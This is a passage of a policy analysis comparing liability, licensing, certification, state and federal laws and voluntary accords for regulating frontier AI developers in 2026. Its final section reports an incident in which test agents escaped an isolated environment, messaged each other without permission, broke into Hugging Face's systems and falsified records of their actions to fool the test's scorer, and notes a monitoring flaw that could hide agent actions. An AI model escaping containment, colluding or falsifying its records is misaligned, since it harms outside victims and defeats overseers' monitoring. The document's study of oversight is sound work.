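Ball defends this by comparing AI with the telephone. Nobody can sue a phone company because a criminal used a phone, and he thinks making AI developers pay for every misuse of a general form of intelligence would destroy the industry. He also notes that only about half the money from injury lawsuits reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the American programme for vaccine injuries. But that programme pays victims from a fund, and a safe harbour without one would save legal fees but leave victims with no compensation.

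Kierans and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the nuclear industry, where operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operator's security was inadequate. They want the same rule for AI. Ball would also deny protection to a developer with inadequate security, but he wants a certifier to judge this in advance, while Kierans and colleagues would let a court judge it afterwards. They would also reward certification, but by capping liability, so victims could still recover some compensation.

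Ball offers some compromises. The safe harbour could end at $500 million of property damage or a certain number of deaths. Alternatively, certification could create a rebuttable presumption, so a court would assume the developer was careful until the victim proved otherwise. This would preserve the check the tugboat rule provides, though Ball expects some developers would then decline to join.

The usual objection is that developers will choose the most lenient certifier, as banks did with credit-rating agencies. Ball answers this with the collective penalty in the table. If a lax body certifies a developer that then causes a major harm, the commission can withdraw the body's licence, and all its other clients lose their protection too. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid bodies known to be lenient.

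Whether the threat of revocation deters a developer from using a lenient body depends on how likely revocation is and how much the developer stands to gain or lose. If a lenient body saves a developer $50 million a year in testing and delays, and the safe harbour is worth $200 million a year, the developer has a financial reason to avoid that body only if the body has more than a 25% chance of losing its licence in a given year. Few licensing authorities revoke licences nearly that often. The threat would be stronger if revocation also removed protection for harm that had already happened, because the developer could then lose far more than a year's benefit.

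Revocation would also become harder as a body grew. If one body certified every leading developer, closing it would expose them all to lawsuits at once, and the commission would be under great pressure not to do it. Ball himself calls the penalty a "blunt instrument". A commission that could also fine a body, or suspend its right to take new clients, would have penalties for less extreme cases.

A safe harbour weakens insurance as well. A developer that nobody can sue for misuse has much less to insure, so it has less interest in a premium discount and insurers have less reason to monitor it. Legislators who wanted both a safe harbour and the incentives that insurance creates would have to leave certified developers with some liability.

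### Permission before release

Licensing reverses the burden of proof. A regulator that relies on fines must discover and prove a breach, while a licensing agency can withhold approval until the developer has shown that its model meets the standard. Licensing also avoids the problem of a developer that is too poor to pay, since it applies before any harm occurs.

Drug regulation is the classic example of licensing. In 1960 a company asked the US Food and Drug Administration for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly asked for better evidence of its safety. Before she got it, doctors discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Because the drug had not been approved in the United States, the country had very few cases, a better result than any fine or lawsuit could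 have achieved.

Kelsey could ask for specific studies that drug companies knew how to carry out. An AI agency without a comparable standard would have to approve or refuse models based on instinct or suspicion, and developers would have little idea how to prepare. The release restrictions of June 2026 had much the same problem.

Licensing can also be slow. An eight-week review would take half of the roughly 110 days between major model releases. At the earlier high estimate of $385 million a week, that delay would cost a developer about $3 billion in revenue. Officials have a personal reason to take their time, because the public blames them for approving a dangerous product but rarely notices the benefits it missed when they held one up. Ball adds that developers update their models almost weekly, so the standard would also have to define which changes need a new licence.

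Delay can defeat the purpose of an authorisation scheme if customers turn to unauthorised services. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) report in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, that the US government's programme for authorising cloud services could not keep up with applications, and that some federal agencies used unauthorised services in the meantime.

Capture is the other common objection. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees carry out much of the certification of the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings triggered flight-control software that the regulator had not fully understood. An AI agency would depend at least as much on developers' expertise.

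Ball also worries that lawyers, doctors and media companies could capture a licensing agency, lobbying it to hold back AI products that compete with them. He thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly. He also doubts that Congress would fund the agency properly. He points to the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which lacked money and modern computers despite support from both parties. The same bureau imposed the licence requirement on Anthropic's models a year later.

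A licence to release a model would not cover internal use, such as the exercise in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A licence to train a model or use it internally would cover this, but it would be much harder to enforce, because internal use, unlike a public release, is easy to hide.

### Government, buyers or industry in charge

An agency can approve a company's safeguards instead of reviewing every release. Mitch and colleagues designed three such schemes for AI security, meaning protection against theft, tampering and misuse, and compared them with self-regulation. They studied seven existing American schemes in sectors such as nuclear power, health care and payment cards, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. The ratings in the table are the researchers' judgments.

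| | Government-run | Procurement-based | Industry-run | Self-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why a developer takes part | The law requires it | It wants federal contracts | It fears for its reputation | It sees a commercial benefit |
| How the scheme checks | Government inspections and simulated attacks | Accredited outside assessors | Outside auditors and an industry committee | No common check |
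| Toughest sanction | Suspension of training or release | Loss of permission to supply agencies | Loss of certificate and public disclosure | None |
| Level of security | High | Medium | Medium-low | Low |
| Likely compliance | High | Medium | Medium-low | Low |
| Burden on industry | Heavy | Medium | Light | Light |

In the government version, the agency would set its strictest requirements for developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. These developers would have to submit a security plan for approval and show that it could withstand attacks by foreign states. Fines for the worst failures would start at $10 million and rise daily, for example by $5 million.

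Mitch and colleagues suggest capping total fines at a share of yearly revenue, such as 2%. For the developer with $20 billion in revenue, the cap would be $400 million, or about a week's revenue, and fines would reach it after 78 days of continuous violation. The power to stop the developer from training or releasing models would therefore matter much more than the fines.

The procurement version could start sooner, because the White House could create it through purchasing rules without a new law. But developers can decline government work, so the requirements can be only as strict as the value of the contracts justifies to them. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms shows that a developer may turn down even a very large customer.

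The industry version would draw on developers' expertise, and developers might more willingly follow rules they had helped to write. Such schemes have a mixed record. American electricity companies ran a voluntary reliability scheme for years, but some did not fully follow it until a 2005 law made the standards enforceable. A later government review found that the industry's cybersecurity standards still left out some recognised good practices. In the payment-card industry's own scheme, some scanning tools missed known weaknesses, so insecure companies received certificates.

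Government schemes have failed in other ways. Officials did not update the cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants for more than ten years. The law behind the programme expired in 2023, so the agency can no longer enforce the programme. The US health department at first relied on organisations to assess their own protection of medical records. When it began to audit a sample of them, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department had a similar experience with its contractors in 2019.

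These cases make a good argument for independent checks, whoever is in charge, but are weaker support for the ranking in the table. Mitch and colleagues say there is too little public data on the security of the companies in these schemes to tell which approach works best. They also interviewed few current employees of AI developers, who would know most about the burden.

### How many bodies should demand the same standard

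Governments can combine these devices, and Brundage would do so, partly to protect against capture. If a regulator, an insurer and a large customer each have a 30% chance of becoming too lenient, and they fail independently, the chance that all three do is 2.7%.

Liability, insurance and licensing may not fail independently, however. If all three accept the same certificate, a lenient certifier weakens all of them at once, and so does a shared standard that omits an important danger. Protecting against a weak standard requires some variety in standards and assessors, because having several enforcers only helps when one of the enforcers is weak.

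Developers can comply with many differing rules at extra expense. If one state requires a report within 15 days of an incident and another within three, a developer can meet both by reporting within three. Other rules conflict outright, such as one that requires developers to keep customers' conversations for a year so that investigators can study misuse, and another that requires them to delete those conversations after a month. Even compatible rules can take up too much of scarce experts' time if each body insists on its own audit.

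Developers have pressed this point in the United States, where ARI counted three states with laws on frontier safety frameworks by August 2026. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for what it called "reverse federalism". Under this plan, Congress would turn the main provisions of recent and pending state laws into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

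Brundage favours a single federal law and also wants several sources of pressure. These are compatible as long as insurers, customers and courts can still demand more than the law does. But under a single federal law, states could not step in if Congress wrote a weak standard or failed to update it. Congress would do more damage if it also overrode state negligence law, because courts could then no longer hold a developer to a higher level of care than the federal law required.

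Much of the cost comes from repeated testing, and different bodies could share the tests while setting their own pass marks. In the earlier audit example, a developer's classifiers blocked 97% of harmful requests. An insurer might give a discount for anything above 95%, while a federal regulator might require 99% before release. Both could use the same audit report, so the developer would pay for it only once.

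## Laws, bills and voluntary agreements compared

At the end of 2026, frontier developers faced one European law and a growing set of American state laws. Members of Congress and two of the developers had proposed federal laws, and six companies had made voluntary commitments at the White House. The table shows who writes the standard in each arrangement, what happens after a breach, and who checks compliance.

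| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | What happens after a breach | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice (in force) | Lawmakers set the duties, experts drafted the code, and developers decide how much risk is acceptable | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible withdrawal from the market | The European Commission and, in many cases, outside evaluators |
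| State laws: California's SB 53 (in force), New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027), Illinois' SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developers, on topics the law lists | Civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for a repeat violation in New York | State officials, mostly from developers' own reports; in Illinois, auditors as well |
| FRONTIER Act (bill in the House) | Congress sets the duties, and developers write their risk-management frameworks | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend work that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Independent auditors |
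| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers write safety plans | A judge can halt a model in a few extreme cases | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Developers write frameworks, and CAISI develops the tests | "Enforceable consequences", which OpenAI does not specify | CAISI before release, and a private auditor every year |
| White House accord (signed) | The six signatories | Nothing in the accord itself | An auditor the company chooses |
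| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | A body set up by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Not yet decided | Auditors the body certifies |

In nearly every row, developers write a large part of the standard themselves. The arrangements differ much more in the consequences of breaking a promise and in how likely an outsider is to notice.

### The EU's law

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 53, so the Act also covers some developers that American laws do not.

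The provider of such a model has to test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties are broad, and the July 2025 code of practice makes them more precise. For example, a signatory has two days to report that its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act but not for breaching the code. The Commission accepts the code as a way to show compliance, so signing spares a company from having to persuade officials by other means.

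This connects the standard to the penalty fairly well. The weak point is that signatories still decide how much risk is acceptable. They must explain the decision to the Commission's AI Office, which can challenge it but does not approve models before release.

The EU also has strong powers to gather evidence. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. Signatories must bring in independent evaluators too, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. Qualified evaluators are so scarce that the last exception may often apply.

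The EU has the most complete set of powers in the table but has had very little time to use them. The Commission could not fine these providers until 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Nobody knows yet whether the Commission would fine a large American company anything near the maximum.

### What the states require

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a frontier safety framework and then follow it. If the developer doesn't, California's attorney general can sue. Responsible Care had no such enforcement in its first decade.

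But SB 53 penalizes developers for breaking their own commitments, not for taking dangerous risks. A developer may loosen its framework at any time if it publishes the new version within 30 days and gives its reasons. The law would therefore not stop a company from dropping a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

Under SB 53, California gets most of its evidence from the developers. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They also send the office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law also protects whistleblowers. It does not require an audit, but developers must describe how they use outside assessors.

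The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. They removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

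New York still goes further than California in some ways. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has some experience examining companies that know more about their own businesses than it does.

Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires an audit, but only from 2028. If major models keep appearing about every 110 days, a developer could release three or four before its first compulsory audit begins.

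California has also passed SB 813, which provides for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which provides for a state register of AI auditors. A register makes it easier to remove a bad auditor, but certification alone did not keep Gujarat's pollution auditors honest.

### Three proposals for a federal law

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary with the developer's size.

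 The bill bases coverage on how much a developer spends on AI research and development.

Anthropic had shared its own draft bill with members of Congress by early November. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarizes the draft, which Anthropic has not published. It builds on a framework from June, which would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. A start-up with no sales and a research budget of $3 billion would meet the budget threshold but avoid the heaviest duties in SB 53, which depend on revenue. Spending is the better measure because a company can build a dangerous model before it sells anything.

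Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and regularly review each developer. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours. This would give the government evidence it can act on, whereas an auditor under the White House accord reports to the company's board. But a developer's staff may speak less freely to someone who has to pass on what they say.

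OpenAI set out its plan on 2 June in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A private auditor would check every year whether a large developer follows its framework. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

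Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed the plan clause by clause. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the evaluation would bind developers only as far as CAISI could keep up with them. If five developers each released a major model every 110 days, and CAISI evaluated one model at a time and took 30 days for each, the developers would release about 17 models a year and CAISI would finish evaluating about 12. More than a quarter of the models would go on sale without a completed evaluation.

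Khan also objects that the annual audit would not test whether a developer's public reports are complete or whether its redactions are justified. She suggests that developers file an unredacted version with a regulator. She adds that a government team might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers to assess.

OpenAI's plan includes one practical incentive. Federal agencies would stop using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, so a developer that avoided evaluation would lose government customers. OpenAI also opposes blanket safe harbours from liability, though Khan notes that it leaves others to write the liability rule.

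### Who could stop a model

The proposals differ most over the power to stop a dangerous model. The table includes the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) also introduced on 23 July.

| Arrangement | Who can stop a model | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a developer that refuses | The measure is necessary and appropriate to enforce the Act |
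| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | Developing, releasing or internally using the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | An incident of a kind the bill covers |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
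| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody | CAISI can only recommend changes |

Anthropic's draft is narrower than its entry in the table suggests. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. In June, the Commerce Department sent a letter forcing Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos. It could not have used this power to do that.

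After that experience, Anthropic has an understandable reason to want a judge involved, but it also has a commercial one. The Commerce Department would have to convince the judge of a billion-dollar risk before anything had gone wrong, using evidence that the developer largely controls. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents AI companies have disclosed caused damage on that scale. The draft also seems to restrict the government more than Anthropic's June framework does. As Khan describes that framework, the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed its tests.

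The FRONTIER Act has the opposite weakness, because the Secretary of Commerce would personally make the finding of catastrophic risk. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) quotes the bill as allowing an "emergency order" based on that finding. The Secretary could act quickly and could also halt internal use. ARI's proposal falls between the two, since officials could act at once but would soon need a court's approval.

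A power to shut down a model also needs a penalty for companies that ignore the order. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company that defied an emergency order would pay up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day. If most of that came from the model, the fine alone might not make the developer comply, although a court could also order it to comply and punish its managers for contempt if they refused.

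### Whether federal law should override the states

Congress can make a federal rule a floor, which lets states require more, or a ceiling, which does not. The table shows which deadline would apply in two states if Congress required developers to report incidents within seven days.

| Federal rule | California, now 15 days | New York, 72 hours from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 7 days | 72 hours |
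| Ceiling | 7 days | 7 days |
| Congress overrides state law before the federal system is ready | None | None |

Khan's main criticism of OpenAI's plan concerns the last row. Congress can cancel state laws on the day it passes a bill, but CAISI would need years to develop tests and certify assessors. Even definitions take time. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report. Congress could avoid a gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement was working.

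As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state rules for only three years. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would instead keep state laws that protect people better than the federal law would. She had not turned it into a bill by late November.

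Lieu also wants federal law to set a minimum standard. He is open to it displacing state rules if the standard is reasonable, but he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and OpenAI proposes overriding those that deal with the same frontier risks.

The developers' argument is strongest for rules that conflict or duplicate paperwork, but SB 53 already offers a way to reduce duplication without a federal override. California's emergency office can recognise a federal reporting rule at least as strict as its own, and a developer that follows the federal rule then meets the state's reporting requirement as well.

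A ceiling would also end the states' experiments with stricter rules before anyone is sure which rules work. OpenAI itself praises the states as laboratories for AI policy.

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI policies without waiting for Congress. According to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year*, a December 2025 executive order set up a process for identifying state AI policies to challenge and linked that process to federal grants. In January 2026, the Justice Department created a task force to bring the challenges. But an executive order cannot repeal state laws, so they stay in force unless Congress or a court sets them aside.

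The November 2026 midterm elections changed the prospects for all these bills. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and House Democrats have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. Bills that have not passed by 3 January will lapse, so the FRONTIER Act's supporters would have to reintroduce it. A Democratic version would be more likely to contain a floor, but President Trump could veto it, and an override takes two-thirds of each house. Crowell & Moring therefore expects opportunities for bipartisan agreement but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

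Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a California state senator, will also join the House. He proposes independently verified safety standards and fines for violating them, which would go beyond SB 53.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on 29 September 2026, which the six companies are already supposed to be following. Each company promises to set up internal controls, have an internal team check them, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for ensuring that the company fixes any problems.

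Much of the accord reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) is worded too loosely to audit. For instance, companies promise "robust" controls and technology that behaves as intended. The most concrete commitment is to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An auditor could at least look for cases where a model had done this.

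The accord contains no penalties and puts no agency in charge, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review adds that the accord has no rules on who counts as an independent auditor, how auditors should test, or whether anyone must publish the results. A company could hire a friendly auditor, keep a bad report private and still say it had kept its promise.

At a meeting on 3 December, administration officials and the six companies set two deadlines. By 31 December, the companies will hire an external auditor and form an internal team. By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum internal standards and will aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance, according to the White House statement that CNA quotes.

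This order means each auditor could spend up to a month with a client before there is an agreed minimum standard to check it against. The auditor might use that time to learn the company's systems, but if it helped to write the standards, it would later be checking its own work. The companies' deadline for the technical controls is even weaker, because by 31 December they only have to announce a process for introducing them.

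The accord does promise to be faster, since companies that keep to these dates will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires any. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law.

A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is following up the accord. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of its leaders is building a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force told companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but it did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

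### Can the FTC enforce a promise?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the best case for the accord. It argues that companies and officials can adapt a voluntary commitment as the technology changes, while a detailed law could soon be out of date. Auditors may find a flaw in a company's procedures before anyone gets hurt. Developers can choose a specialist auditor without waiting for the government to license one. If something goes wrong, the audit records would help a court tell recklessness from an accident nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

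Cato also thinks the accord can have legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the American ban on deceptive business practices. A company that publicly promised an outside audit and never had one might therefore face an FTC case, even though no law required the audit.

The FTC can enforce some promises much more easily than others. It has to show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers, and that the claim mattered to their decisions. It could prove fairly easily that a company had no auditor, but proving that the company's controls were not "robust" would be much harder because the accord never defines the word. In the formula for the expected penalty, *q* is therefore fairly high for the promise to have an auditor and very low for the promise of robust controls.

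The penalty for a first deception is also weak. The FTC usually obtains an order telling the company to stop, and in 2021 the Supreme Court closed the main route it had used to recover money for customers. The FTC can generally seek civil penalties only if the company then breaks the order. These are a little over $50,000 per violation, but violations can add up quickly. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had broken a 2012 privacy order. An AI developer would therefore face a much greater threat if it broke an order than it would for a first deception.

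The FTC can punish a company only for breaking promises it has made and not openly withdrawn. Cato acknowledges that a new developer that never signed the accord has promised nothing. It suggests that courts might treat the accord as the industry's normal practice and hold non-signatories to it, but accepts that this would take time.

Politics could weaken enforcement too. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson helps lead the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). He will probably hear about problems early, but suing a signatory would mean admitting that an agreement his task force oversees had failed.

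Cato also has reservations, more about the government than the companies. The accord does not specify who decides whether controls are robust, whether a good audit protects a company from prosecution, or whether officials might respond to a breach with export controls, as they did with Fable. Cato believes this leaves the executive free to punish companies with little justification. Supporters of binding law share this complaint, because a statute would limit officials as well as developers.

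### What FINRA has

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a more permanent form of self-regulation. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States create a body to test the most powerful models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers and is funded by them. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of operating in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

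The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. They then planned to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027 without that oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes this account to The Information and adds that, according to later reports, the body would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The table compares it with FINRA.

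| | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and hears appeals | No government supervision |
| Membership | The law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to join | No law requires developers to join |
| Penalties | It can fine, suspend or expel members | Not yet decided |
| Access to records | Members must hand over documents and testify when asked | Whatever developers agree to |

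FINRA's power comes largely from the law behind it. A broker that FINRA expels generally loses the right to deal with the public, so it can't avoid a fine by resigning. If the Standards Authority expelled Google, Google could keep selling Gemini. It would suffer some embarrassment and perhaps higher insurance premiums, but its rivals might suffer more if Google's fees had paid for a third of the body's budget. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and could do without almost any one of them.

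SEC supervision also protects FINRA from antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that stock exchanges could fix brokers' commissions because the SEC supervised the practice. Three AI companies that agreed to delay their models would have no such supervisor to cite in their defense. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks the government for legal certainty that developers may work together on safety, which suggests that the company recognizes this problem.

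The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere competes with them, but its question about who writes the rules is fair. The standards body's founders would decide which tests to require, and a $5 million test that Google could easily afford would be a serious expense for a start-up.

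FINRA partly addresses this problem by requiring members of the public to outnumber industry representatives on its board. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that even this can fail if the public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest. It wants neutral funders to pay for deciding what counts as safe, and industry to pay only for shared testing equipment. Hassabis expected most of the funding to come from industry, because testing needs expensive experts and computing power. Having governments or foundations pay for writing standards, which is relatively cheap, could satisfy both.

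The Council on Foreign Relations also identifies problems that FINRA never had. An AI evaluator's records, unlike a broker's, might contain methods for attacking a power grid, and a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. FINRA's examiners can compare a broker's accounts with its trades, but the science of measuring frontier models is still unsettled. The Council's article appeared in July, when the plan still included government supervision, and dropping that supervision made most of these problems worse.

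FINRA has missed serious misconduct despite its powers. In 2009 a committee of its own board found that it had failed to follow up warnings about Allen Stanford, who ran a $7 billion fraud. A weaker body for AI would be unlikely to do better at catching a developer determined to deceive it. It could still do useful work with honest developers, such as agreeing on what counts as an incident or how long an evaluator needs with a model. Congress could later make those rules compulsory, and courts and insurers could start using them before then.

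## The July 2026 Hugging Face attack and the three levers

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. Agents running on these models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked alone had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

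According to OpenAI (2026), most of these agents ran on a research prototype that the company never intended to release. This makes the case a difficult test for safety standards, many of which take effect only when a developer releases a model.

### Which rules covered an internal test

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, requires safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capabilities. It also requires them during development, but only for a model with "Critical" capabilities. The framework covers some agents that OpenAI deploys only internally, but it is debatable whether running a test counts as deployment.

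California's SB 53 does apply to unreleased models. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. But the developer writes that explanation and can keep it vague. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) reported that a watchdog accused OpenAI in February of violating the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI denied it.

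The law's duty to report critical safety incidents might not cover the attack either. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported any injuries. A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring also counts, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the researchers examined contained small, successful falsifications. The agents were trying to fool the program that scored the test. Lawyers could argue about whether that program was one of OpenAI's controls, and whether such small falsifications showed a higher catastrophic risk.

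Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, complained that reporting such incidents "is still voluntary", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. He may be right about this attack, but SB 53 makes reporting mandatory for some incidents.

OpenAI's own rules had a simpler gap. The company already had safeguards that might have stopped the attack but did not use them in this test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test. It also says that the company's chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an AI system checks a model's written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

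The second estimate may be generous, because it assumes the monitoring system OpenAI was using in August, after it had studied the attack. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off some safeguards for the test, since a model that refuses to attack anything will look less capable than it is. But that reason does not apply to monitoring, which can run without changing the model's answers.

The test was also faulty. Before the attack, 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Wijk and colleagues found that some tasks were unintentionally impossible. A standard for tests could require developers to look for such tasks and to let models report them without losing marks. But removing every unsolved task would be a mistake, because testers need some very hard tasks to measure the best models.

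OpenAI has since written stricter rules. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning. After an alert of the highest severity, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. An auditor could check fairly easily whether OpenAI follows both rules.

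The rules still depend on how well the monitoring works. During their three-week exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from one of the company's monitoring systems. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

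### How the facts came out

Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The table shows how the public learned the main facts.

| Date in 2026 | Source | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its models had carried out the attack during a test |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The main model was an internal prototype, and agents had also used accounts on four other services |
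| 5 August | OpenAI, at the Black Hat security conference | Agents had communicated without permission since May, and had also broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure |
| 26 August | OpenAI, and staff from METR and Redwood, in separate reports | OpenAI had missed earlier warnings, and about 700 agents had joined the attack |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | OpenAI had told the state about more than 80 losses of control during testing |

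OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and the company went public two days later. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, there would have been no outside victim to notice the attack.

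Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that a team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to similar activity in the same cybersecurity test, but the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. Agents then overloaded an internal system, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

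OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July failure did not know how significant the agents' messages were. In its blog post, the company says that some earlier signals "should have" triggered a response sooner, but in its technical report, published the same day, it says only that they "could have". This difference may matter in court, because the blog post comes closer to admitting fault.

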